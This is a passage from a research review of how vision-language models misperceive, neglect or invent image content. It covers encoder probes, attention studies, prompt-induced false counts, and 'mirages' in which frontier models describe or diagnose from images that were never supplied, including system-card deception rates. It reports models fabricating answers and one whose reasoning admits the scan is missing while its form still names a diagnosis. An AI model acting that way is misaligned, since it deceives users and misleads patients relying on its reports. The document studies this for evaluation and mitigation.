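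| Add noise | Errors rise early | Answers barely change | Errors rise, but the model keeps answering |
| Crop or add tokens | Errors fall | Little change | Errors persist where the image lacks the answer |
| Permit "I cannot tell" | Abstains on images it cannot make out | Abstention unrelated to image quality | Rarely abstains, even on pure noise |
| State that the image is missing | Abstains | Abstains, because the text now supplies the fact | Often answers anyway |
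| Probe for the object | Near chance | Correct where the answer is wrong | Correct on clear images, uncertain where the model still answers |

Some of these predictions are weaker than others. A model that confidently mistakes a shrub for a dog will not abstain, even though its fault is in perception. A model can also have different faults on different questions, which is why Ding and colleagues, and Hong and Quan, diagnose each question separately.

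### How each test can mislead

Some questions can be answered without the image. Asked what color a banana is, a model that knows most bananas are yellow will give the same correct answer with and without the picture, which doesn't necessarily mean it ignores the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. When three models were compared on MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions.

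This filter also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also skewed towards those whose wording misleads the models. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, below the 20% expected from random guessing. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) instead sorts the correct answers that models give when shown a blank image. Some follow from a hint in the question, such as asking what is unusual about a rose's colour. It attributes the rest to luck if the model gave the options nearly equal probabilities, or to the model's own prior if it strongly preferred one option.

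Black images create another problem, because "No, there is no dog" is true of a black image. Open questions such as "What breed is the dog?" avoid this. A changed answer is also weak evidence that the model uses the image properly. Qwen changed its answers about both the pig and the missing person when given a grey image, so by that test it would have counted as using the image in both cases.

A model's bounding boxes can understate what it sees. On the small-object questions, InternVL3.5-8B placed its boxes correctly only 0.5% of the time but answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% when given no image, so it probably saw more than it could mark with a box.

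Cropping tests have their own bias if they use only objects that are present. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures perception by how often a model still denies an object in a close-up. The larger LLaVA-1.5 did better on this measure than the smaller one (78 against 68). But it also said "yes" more often across the whole benchmark (58% against 47%), so part of its lead may come from a lower threshold for saying "yes". Testing the models on close-ups without the object would settle whether it does.

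Forced-choice formats hide abstention. When a direct answer names none of the options, Ding and colleagues assign it the option with the highest probability, which can turn a refusal into an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) guards against a related error in text models by excluding conditions in which "yes" and "no", or their equivalents, together get less than 30% of the model's probability. When models are allowed to abstain, researchers also have to check how often they do so on images that plainly show the answer.

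Prompts that mention the missing image often also include a request to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three of Asadi and colleagues' benchmarks with such a prompt than when they left out the image without saying so. A guessing test can therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from text alone. To test for a habit of answering, the prompt should state that the image is missing and add no other request to the question.

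Probes can find information that the model cannot use. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) found the right answer in the middle layers during most errors, but replacing those activations almost never changed the output. A probe for dogs may also be detecting the parks where they often appear, so its test images should include parks without dogs. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) allows for imperfect probes by reporting a range, as well as a single estimate, for the share of errors in which the model had the evidence.

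Even d' and c depend on how the question is worded. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked text models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant "use it". In four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a bias toward the word "No". A similar test for images could ask both "Is there a dog in this picture?" and "Is this picture free of dogs?"

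The formulas also break down when a model always gives the same answer, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) replaces each rate x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), which turns 100 hits out of 100 into 0.995. This makes d' and c possible to calculate but does not restore the lost information. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once H is at its ceiling, d' and c both depend on F alone, so they can't distinguish a cautious model from a perceptive one.

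### Before and after preference training

To isolate the effect of preference training, a researcher would need to run the whole battery on the model just before and just after that stage, with the same images, prompts and sampling settings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, changes both sensitivity and criterion.

If c falls while d' and the probe's accuracy hold steady, training has made the model readier to say "yes", as in the change from the original model to B. If d' falls, as it does from the original to C, the probe and the edited images help explain why. Neglect is suggested if the probe still detects the dog, and a loss of perception if it no longer does. If the model abstains less when images are missing but performs as before on real ones, it has become more disposed to answer.

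To isolate the effect of preference training, a study needs to compare the model just before and just after that stage. Laubrock asked text models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and followed two models through each stage of training. The change in how they answered arose during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example dialogues, not during the later preference stage. Someone who compared only the first and last versions could have attributed the change to preference training. A control model trained for just as long on only the preferred answers would also show whether an effect comes from comparing answers or just from the extra training.

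Training can move the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Dong and colleagues found this in four text models, which they trained to imitate copies of themselves whose activations had been shifted towards "Yes".

Neuhaus and Hein's published POPE counts for InternVL2.5-26B give a d' (sensitivity) of 2.57 before preference optimization and 2.56 after it, while c (response bias) falls from −0.23 to −0.46. Judged by POPE's imperfect labels, the model detected objects about as well as before but was more inclined to answer "yes".

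Hong and Quan repeated more of the test battery after training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 3,087 pairs, in which the model's answers to real images were preferred over its answers to black ones. Accuracy barely changed (72.1% to 71.1%), but the share of black images on which the model invented an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. After training, a black image still raised the probability of sentences such as "The image is completely black", so a failure to register the image does not explain the rise.

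Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorized the preferred text without relying more on the image, but their choice of training pairs suggests a simpler explanation. They selected the questions with a rule that counted refusals as invented answers, an error they later corrected. On their evaluation questions, about two thirds of the cases the rule flagged for this model were actually refusals. If the training questions were similar, most of the rejected answers correctly reported a black image, and DPO trained the model to stop giving them.

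## Do models register what they then misreport?

Current models answer most easy questions correctly, and most of their remaining mistakes concern images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and on average these models got every variant right on every try in only 85.8% of the families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

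"Visual perception" is a category of question in this benchmark, so the 73% shows which questions the models got wrong, not why. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed in a trial, so the set over-represents the kinds of questions those models fail. The weak effect of reasoning is a better clue to the cause, because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the encoder lost. But reasoning would help just as little if the model represented the detail and did not use it.

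### What an encoder can lose

The loss of small details is the easiest to explain. The encoder in Sun and colleagues' model accepts images 336 pixels wide, so a phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide has to shrink to a twelfth of its width. A letter 24 pixels tall shrinks to 2 pixels and shares a 14-pixel square with everything around it. Newer encoders, such as the one in Qwen2.5-VL, adapt to the size of the image and can keep more detail. This is probably why extra image tokens helped Ding and colleagues' model so much with small objects.

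Encoders also differ in how much spatial information they keep. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four encoders without a language model. In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and four dots mark possible matches in a second photograph of the same scene, taken from another angle or in different light. The encoder's choice was the candidate whose vector was most similar to the vector at the original point. DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, was right 82% of the time, compared with 53% for CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions.

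In a harder task, the encoder must find the point on another object that serves the same function, such as its handle. DINOv2 got 41% and CLIP got 30%. SigLIP, another encoder trained with captions, got 25%, the same as guessing. Captions rarely describe exactly where things are, which may be why CLIP and SigLIP keep less of that information. But CLIP was better than DINOv2 at matching paintings by style (76% against 68%).

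To count, a model must keep similar objects apart, but its internal representation may blur them. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* looked for directions in the activations of open models that correspond to concepts such as "red". Shifting the activations along such a direction could make a model treat a red flower as blue. The more two directions overlapped, the more often particular visual errors occurred. A model with this fault holds the information in a form that is easy to confuse, rather than losing or ignoring it.

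*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on tasks that need more than one look, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing or following a sequence across the picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. Both models have since had successors, and each task had only five problems. It's also unclear how much of the models' failure is due to perception, since a model could represent all the lines in a drawing and still lose its place while tracing them.

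A wrong answer alone rarely shows whether the model registered what it misreported. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause and attributed 53% to errors in perception, 41% to errors in inferring what the image only implies, and 5% to errors in reasoning. The most common single cause was missing a decisive visual cue (21%), but a model's encoder can capture a cue that its answer misses.

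Giving models a correct description of the image doesn't settle the question either. *Lost in Perception* (2026) tested five models this way on physics and geometry problems with diagrams, and they solved many problems they had failed without the descriptions. It concludes that these failures were perceptual. However, a description would also help a model that represents the diagram but relies mainly on text.

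### Comparing the encoder with the whole model

Fu and colleagues' main experiment addresses this problem. They took existing models that pair each of the four encoders with the same language model, Vicuna. The developers of these models had trained only the projector, so the encoder in each full model was identical to the one that Fu and colleagues tested alone. The team gave the full model the same tasks as multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a blank image. These are the results for DINOv2, in percent correct:

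| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part on two similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same function on two objects | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Which painting matches in style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Which image shows a different object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

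The full model did worse than its encoder on every task, and often no better than it did with a blank image. The same drop appeared with the other three encoders. The full models also favoured much the same answer letters with or without the image.

To trace the information through the model, Fu and colleagues repeated their encoder tests on the image tokens at each later stage. Performance mostly held up through the projector and the language model, with some sharp drops in the final layer. Tuning the prompt by learning up to ten extra vectors from 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped most.

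This is strong evidence that the language model received the information but did not use it. But the comparison favours the encoder. For the encoder's test, the researchers supplied the dots' locations and specified what to compare, whereas the full model had to find the dots, read their letters and work out how to match two pictures. Part of the gap therefore comes from a lack of practice with an unusual task, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions.

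*Encoded but Unused* tests more ordinary questions, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" Its probe takes the image tokens that cover the traffic light, converts each one into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary, and checks whether "red" ranks above the other colours. In the two models tested, the image tokens come before the question, so the question cannot influence them and any evidence the probe finds comes from the image.

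When the models answered wrongly, the probe still found the object and its correct colour, material or shape in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because some of these detections may be spurious, the researchers also added noise to the object and measured how often the probe stopped finding evidence. Their conservative estimates are 77.5% and 61.0%.

Even these lower figures may overstate how much the model ignores the image. Human annotators had marked the object's location for the probe, while the model had to find it in pictures that contained more than 17 objects on average. The model could use the image and still answer incorrectly, for example by reporting the colour of the wrong car.

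The researchers also increased the model's attention to the marked object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors they attributed to unused evidence remained.

### Does looking at the right place help?

Attention is how a language model draws on earlier tokens. Each layer gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next step of the computation. Researchers can display the weights of the image tokens as a heatmap over the picture.

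*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such heatmaps with boxes people had drawn around the evidence for each answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little weight, while layers 16 to 26 focused on small regions that matched the evidence. On average, the deeper layers favoured the evidence even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the image but connected the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in text.

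They then used these heatmaps to improve the answers. They identified the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes, which takes only about 100 examples. For each new question, they averaged the attention from those layers, smoothed it into a mask, and used the mask to highlight regions of the picture. Models from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL) answered more accurately with the highlighted pictures, without further training.

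A large attention weight on a street sign shows that the model drew information from the sign, but not that it could read it, so "seeing" is too strong a word. The gain from highlighting is better evidence of seeing, because highlighting adds no detail that the original picture lacked. However, highlighting may work partly by hiding distractions.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether focused attention leads to correct answers, which would let a heatmap warn users about hallucinations. The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and measured how scattered their attention was, for example by counting the separate clusters of heavily weighted image patches. Over 3,090 questions, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct. A classifier that combined 11 heatmap features correctly predicted whether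 an answer was right only 52% to 55% of the time.

Attention still affected the answers. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. But focused attention did not ensure that the model interpreted those patches correctly. When PaliGemma was shown a dog on a surfboard and asked if the dog was wearing a collar, it focused tightly on one region and answered "No", although the dog had a bright red collar. The probability of "Yes" rose over the first ten layers but had fallen again by layer 14.

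These measurements describe how compact the attention is, not whether it falls on the right object, so comparing a heatmap with the object's known location could still be useful. Qwen2-VL's results deserve less weight because it answered only 28.8% of the questions correctly, which is very low for a set in which about a third were yes-or-no questions.

Disagreement between repeated answers was a better warning sign. When Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to the same question and all ten agreed, the answer was correct 90.8% of the time. They also trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict errors. On POPE's adversarial questions, the LLaVA probe scored 0.956, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, all three models have identical probe scores on a second benchmark of 90 open questions, which is an unlikely coincidence, so these figures need checking. On two further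 benchmarks, the probes predicted errors better than the models' own confidence did in only three of six comparisons.

### When the prompt gives the wrong number

The clearest evidence that models can misreport what they have registered comes from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models of about 7 billion parameters how many objects were in a picture, and kept only the pictures that each model counted correctly. They then asked the same model to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed. For example, a model shown three waterlilies might be asked to "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image".

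When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the correct count. They accepted the false count in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and the size of the error hardly mattered. For example, one model described 59 cats in a picture that showed nine.

The models also became less certain of their counts above four. They still answered the direct question correctly, but assigned less probability to the correct number and more to neighbouring numbers. Uncertainty correlated with accepting the false number in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), but barely in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1). So weak perception may make a model easier to mislead, even when it can produce the right answer.

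To find out how the false number got into the answer, Rudman and colleagues disabled attention heads, the several units in each layer that compute their own attention weights and pass on different information. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average value, which removes whatever that head contributed about the particular prompt and picture. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false number to the true one, then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other two models.

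| Share of answers | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, all heads active | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| False number, top heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, all heads active | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, top heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The models gave the true number far more often, rather than simply leaving numbers out, and no longer mentioned the extra objects they had described in detail. Accuracy on the direct counting question rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than a point in the other models.

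Disabling the same heads also made the models less likely to repeat a wrong colour from the prompt. When a prompt named the wrong colour for an object, such as calling a yellow banana purple, LLaVA-OneVision repeated it 99.0% of the time with the heads active and 4.8% of the time with them disabled. The rate fell from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. These heads therefore seem to copy details from the prompt in general, not just numbers.

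Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and half of their top ten heads are the same. Many of these heads are in the first layer. This suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model and may predate any training on images.

These are cases of image neglect, because the model had enough visual information to answer correctly but the prompt overrode it. But disabling the heads changed scores by no more than a point on POPE, whose questions contain no false statement to copy. So the heads explain why models accept misleading prompts, but not why they hallucinate in general.

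### From small open models to frontier ones

The studies of internal activations and attention all used open models, most with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers cannot inspect the activations of closed ones. Tests of frontier models, such as *Humanity's First Exam*, record only the answers, so no result here shows directly how often a frontier model represents something that it then misreports.

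Fu and colleagues' result is the least likely to carry over at full size. Their main models had frozen encoders and little training on the tasks, and fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples narrowed the gap. They found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders for use with a language model, but these are also older open models.

Rudman and colleagues warn that the heads they found may not have the same role in much larger models. The shift at four objects probably depends on how well a model counts, since confidence also began to fall at four. A frontier model that counts reliably to ten should resist false numbers up to a higher count. Anyone who can prompt the model can check this without access to its activations. Testing the heads requires open weights, but researchers could do it on larger open models.

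The repeated tries in *Humanity's First Exam* offer indirect evidence. An encoder normally converts the same picture into the same vectors every time, so if a model reads the neon sign correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, the difference must have arisen after the encoder. A model is unlikely to guess a list of five colours correctly, so the encoder's output probably contained at least some of the necessary information. That information may still have been so faint that chance decided the answer. Kelly and colleagues' reliability figures combine repeated tries with changes to the question or picture, so they don't show how many errors fit this pattern.

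## What do models say when no image is there?

In the missing-image test, researchers ask a model about an image without supplying one, so any description it gives can't be a misreading of the image. The same thing happens in ordinary use when an upload fails or someone forgets an attachment, and hospital software can pass on a patient's details without the scan.

### Two hundred questions without pictures

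Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 such questions, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent each question as plain text, with no further instructions, to frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the absent image more than 60% of the time.

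Asadi and colleagues call a description of an absent image a mirage. When asked for a number plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. It also gave the size of a crowd as exactly ninety-eight people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both gave textbook anatomical details. Some mirages would be dangerous in a clinic. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke in the left half of the brain from a nonexistent MRI scan.

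The researchers asked GPT-5 whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and they counted every answer that did neither as a mirage. This measures missing disclaimers rather than invented details. An evasive reply could count as a mirage, while an invented description containing "probably" would not, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one. With only 200 questions, chance could also shift a single model's rate by about seven percentage points either way, and ten questions per category are too few to compare categories.

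The rates depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Benchmark prompts often include instructions like this because they improve accuracy when there is an image, but here the instruction implied that visual evidence existed when it didn't. A line stating that one image was attached also raised the rates sharply, including in chat apps, where the models had otherwise noticed missing images more often than through the API.

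Such a line is false, and a model that accepts it makes a different mistake from one that assumes an image unprompted. A model that accepts the line resembles those that Rudman and colleagues misled with wrong numbers. The 60% figure is therefore the better guide to what happens when only the question suggests an image.

### Right answers without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four frontier models on them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they reached with images. This ratio is not adjusted for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 70% with images could keep about 71% of that score by guessing at random.

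The study also claims that, in every case, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, that model answered 32% correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

Still, a model can score well on questions about images using only the text. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It could only have learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written.

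Asadi and colleagues use the same kind of regularity to explain why GPT-5.1 became less accurate when told that the image was missing. Text added to the prompt stated that the image had been removed and asked the model to make its best guess from its knowledge and write down its reason. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the added text in 23 subjects, worse in five, and equally well in two. Random variation would produce a split that uneven only about one time in a thousand.

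Their explanation is that the two prompts lead the model to answer in different ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from obvious clues, such as which answer is most common in general. Without that instruction, it describes the picture as if it were there, which draws on subtler links between the wording of questions and their usual answers. For example, if questions phrased a certain way usually accompany slides of one disease, the model's invented slide will tend to show that disease, and the model will pick the matching option. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate without images on two medical benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

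More simply, the requests to guess, to rely on general knowledge and to write down a reason could each have lowered the score. A model told that the image is gone may also decline to choose an option, which counts as a wrong answer.

### How a patient's description becomes a diagnosis

With no image, the content of a mirage has to come from the prompt and from what the model learned in training. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured how much that content depends on the prompt's description of the patient. The prompts stated that one image was attached and asked for a description and diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole. For each image type, twelve versions of the prompt began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man," combining two ages, two sexes and three words for race (white, Black and brown). A thirteenth version left the patient undescribed. Vohra ran every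 version 100 times on each of three models, for 11,700 answers in total. The models had to fill in a form, but they could leave the diagnosis blank.

The table shows the most common diagnosis in some of these cases, with the share of answers that named it. A dash means the model never gave a diagnosis.

| Image asked about | Patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
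| Skin mole | Not described | – | Benign mole, 16% | Benign mole, 2% |
| Skin mole | White man, 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% | – |
| Skin mole | Black man, 65 | – | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% | – |
| Chest X-ray | Not described | – | Pneumonia, 7% | Normal, 6% |
| Chest X-ray | White man, 32 | – | Collapsed lung, 54% | – |
| Chest X-ray | Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | – |

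Gemini almost always declined to give a diagnosis. Claude usually declined, with a few striking exceptions. GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for all twelve described patients and all three kinds of image. It gave a diagnosis from an absent X-ray 11% of the time when the prompt did not describe the patient. When the prompt did describe the patient, the rate averaged 34% for patients called brown, 55% for white patients and 64% for Black patients.

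A patient's age and race give a model details to use in an answer, but they are no evidence that a scan exists. Similarly, the amnesic patients rarely answered questions about invented people but confabulated about their own lives, where they had more to draw on.

To measure how far a description shifted the answers, Vohra used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

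P is the distribution of answers without a description of the patient, Q is the distribution with one, and KL is the same divergence that appears in the RLHF objective. With logarithms to base 2, the result ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. For Claude and the mole, P is 100% blank, and Q is 94% melanoma and 6% blank. M, the average of P and Q, is 47% melanoma and 53% blank. The two KL terms are about 0.92 and 0.75, and their average is 0.83, the largest shift in the study.

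Claude's shift came entirely from answering in cases where it had previously declined. GPT-5.4 also changed which disease it named. Asked about a brain MRI, it mostly named multiple sclerosis for young women and meningioma, a usually benign tumour, for old women.

Some of these diagnoses match real differences between groups. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black adults in the United States. Vohra could not tell whether the models were applying realistic frequencies or repeating a bias in their training text. Either way, the diagnosis came from the words in the prompt. A model could use the same associations when a real scan is attached, and its answer would look just like a reading of the scan.

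In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Someone who read only the reasoning would count these as refusals, while software that read only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma. Claude also marked the separate field for whether an image was present as "true" in all 100 forms, possibly because the prompt had mentioned an attachment. GPT-5.4 gave its most diagnoses, 77, for the young Black man's X-ray, and acknowledged the missing image in none of them.

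Vohra then replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion". Claude's rate of melanoma diagnoses for the older white man fell from 94% to zero. For an older woman described as brown, GPT-5.4 named seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, about as often (65%, compared with 62% before). Vohra concludes that mirages are a family of different failures, some of which depend on a particular word.

The change of noun also weakens one of the study's checks. Vohra had rephrased the prompts in three ways and found that this changed Claude's answers only about a tenth as much as describing the patient did. But changing a single noun eliminated the effect of the description. The effect of rewording evidently depends on which words change, so a model that passes a missing-image test in one phrasing may fail it in another.

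The differences between the three models are hard to attribute to their training, because Claude answered without step-by-step reasoning while the other two reasoned at a medium setting. Anthropic's system turns reasoning off when a developer forces the model to fill in a form.

### Rewarding models for admitting that an image is missing

Developers can train against this behaviour directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier reasoning models had invented answers when a tool failed or an image was unavailable. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some of these tasks, OpenAI had removed something essential, such as the image a question referred to.

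OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. It classified 87% of the responses from o3, the previous reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a change in the opposite direction. It compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking and separated prompts with strict output requirements (for example, to output only an integer) from more lenient ones.

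| CharXiv without images | What OpenAI counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Deceptive responses | o3: 87% | GPT-5 Thinking: 9% |
| December 2025, strict format | Attempted answers | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 34.3% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 88.8% |
| December 2025, lenient format | Attempted answers | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 34.1% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 54% |

The table's rates can safely be compared only within each card, so 9%, 34% and 89% should not be read as a rise. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The December card lists its results under the heading "Deception rate", but its test measures whether the model attempts an answer at all. "I can't see the chart, but my guess is 40" would count as an attempt, but it isn't deceptive.

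OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's increase to a conflict between following instructions and abstaining. A model told to output only an integer can't report a missing chart without breaking the instruction, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. The figures support this explanation only in part. GPT-5.2 attempted far more answers under strict formats than under lenient ones, but even under lenient formats its attempt rate was about 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's. The format made almost no difference for GPT-5.1.

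An invented answer is also hardest to catch in a strict format. Developers use strict formats when a program, rather than a person, will read the output. A program that expects an integer will accept a made-up one without any sign that the chart was missing.

GPT-5.2 became much more willing than GPT-5.1 to answer without an image, but it did not become less honest in general. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% of GPT-5.1's. On questions that required a web search while the browsing tool returned only errors, the failure rate was about the same (9.1% for GPT-5.2 and 9.4% for GPT-5.1).

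In the August results, GPT-5 Thinking improved most over o3 on missing images and on broken browsing tools (61% to 11%), both of which closely resemble tasks it had trained on. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, it recognized 53% of the cases where it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3. The scores are not on the same scale, but they similarly suggest that the model learned to spot particular kinds of impossible task more than to abstain in general.

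None of these figures isolates the effect of preference optimization. OpenAI does not disclose its full training mix, and it did not publish results for a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained without the impossible tasks. The rewards for admitting that an input was missing are the most likely reason for the fall from 87% to 9%, since they targeted this behaviour, but o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differ in other ways. The results show how much post-training (the stages after pretraining) can change this behaviour, but they don't show what effect DPO would have.

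### Tests of later models

Anthropic tests for the same fault within a broader category it calls input hallucinations. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic wrote 500 prompts with something missing. Some mentioned a missing attachment, some contained an unfilled template placeholder, and others referred to an earlier conversation that never happened. Mythos Preview invented the missing material less often than any other Claude model in the comparison.

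Anthropic selected these prompts because Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them, according to the card. That selection raises the older model's hallucination rate and makes almost any successor look better. The prompts also mix absent attachments with other gaps, so the overall rate doesn't show how the model handles missing images.

A second set of 500 prompts called for running code, reading files or querying databases, but the models had no tools for these tasks. Earlier Claude models often wrote a fake tool call and a fake result. Mythos Preview consistently replied that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command users could run themselves.

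In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 renamed the category "situational hallucinations". It treats a reply about an attachment that nobody provided as a problem of self-awareness, and a wrong date or an invented citation as a problem of calibrating knowledge. Doctors make a similar distinction in Anton syndrome, where blindness alone does not explain why a patient claims to see. But the test records only whether the model mentions that the attachment is missing, which does not establish self-awareness.

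Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that Opus 5 made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8 in honesty tests, even though it was more accurate overall. The tests have no separate heading for missing context, but this result bears on how readily the model answers, since one would expect a model that abstains less to give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

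OpenAI's later system cards contain related evidence from text. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in tests on health conversations, the model sought much less context than GPT-5.2 did, which was a weakness when information might be missing. The deception tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) include tasks that normally require a search, but with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement on a closely related problem, but GPT-5.2's results are a reason not to assume that it extends to images.

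### Overlooking the gap or answering anyway

A mirage has two possible explanations. The model may not take into account that the image is missing, or it may do so and answer anyway. A failure of perception can't be the cause, because there is nothing to see. Neither can image neglect in the strict sense, because the model has no representation of an image to neglect.

In the common design that feeds images to the language model as tokens, a missing image is not hard to detect, because the input contains no image tokens. But the model uses this difference only if training has made its answers depend on it. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning visual evidence or an attachment in the prompt made mirages more frequent, which suggests that the wording often matters more than whether an image is present.

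Other results suggest that some models notice the image is missing and answer anyway. The clearest case is Claude's 62 forms, where the reasoning mentioned the missing image but Claude still gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.2's sensitivity to the output format also fits this explanation, because an instruction to output only an integer makes a missing chart harder to report but no harder to notice. Both explanations are probably right for some models and prompts, and both describe a learned way of responding.

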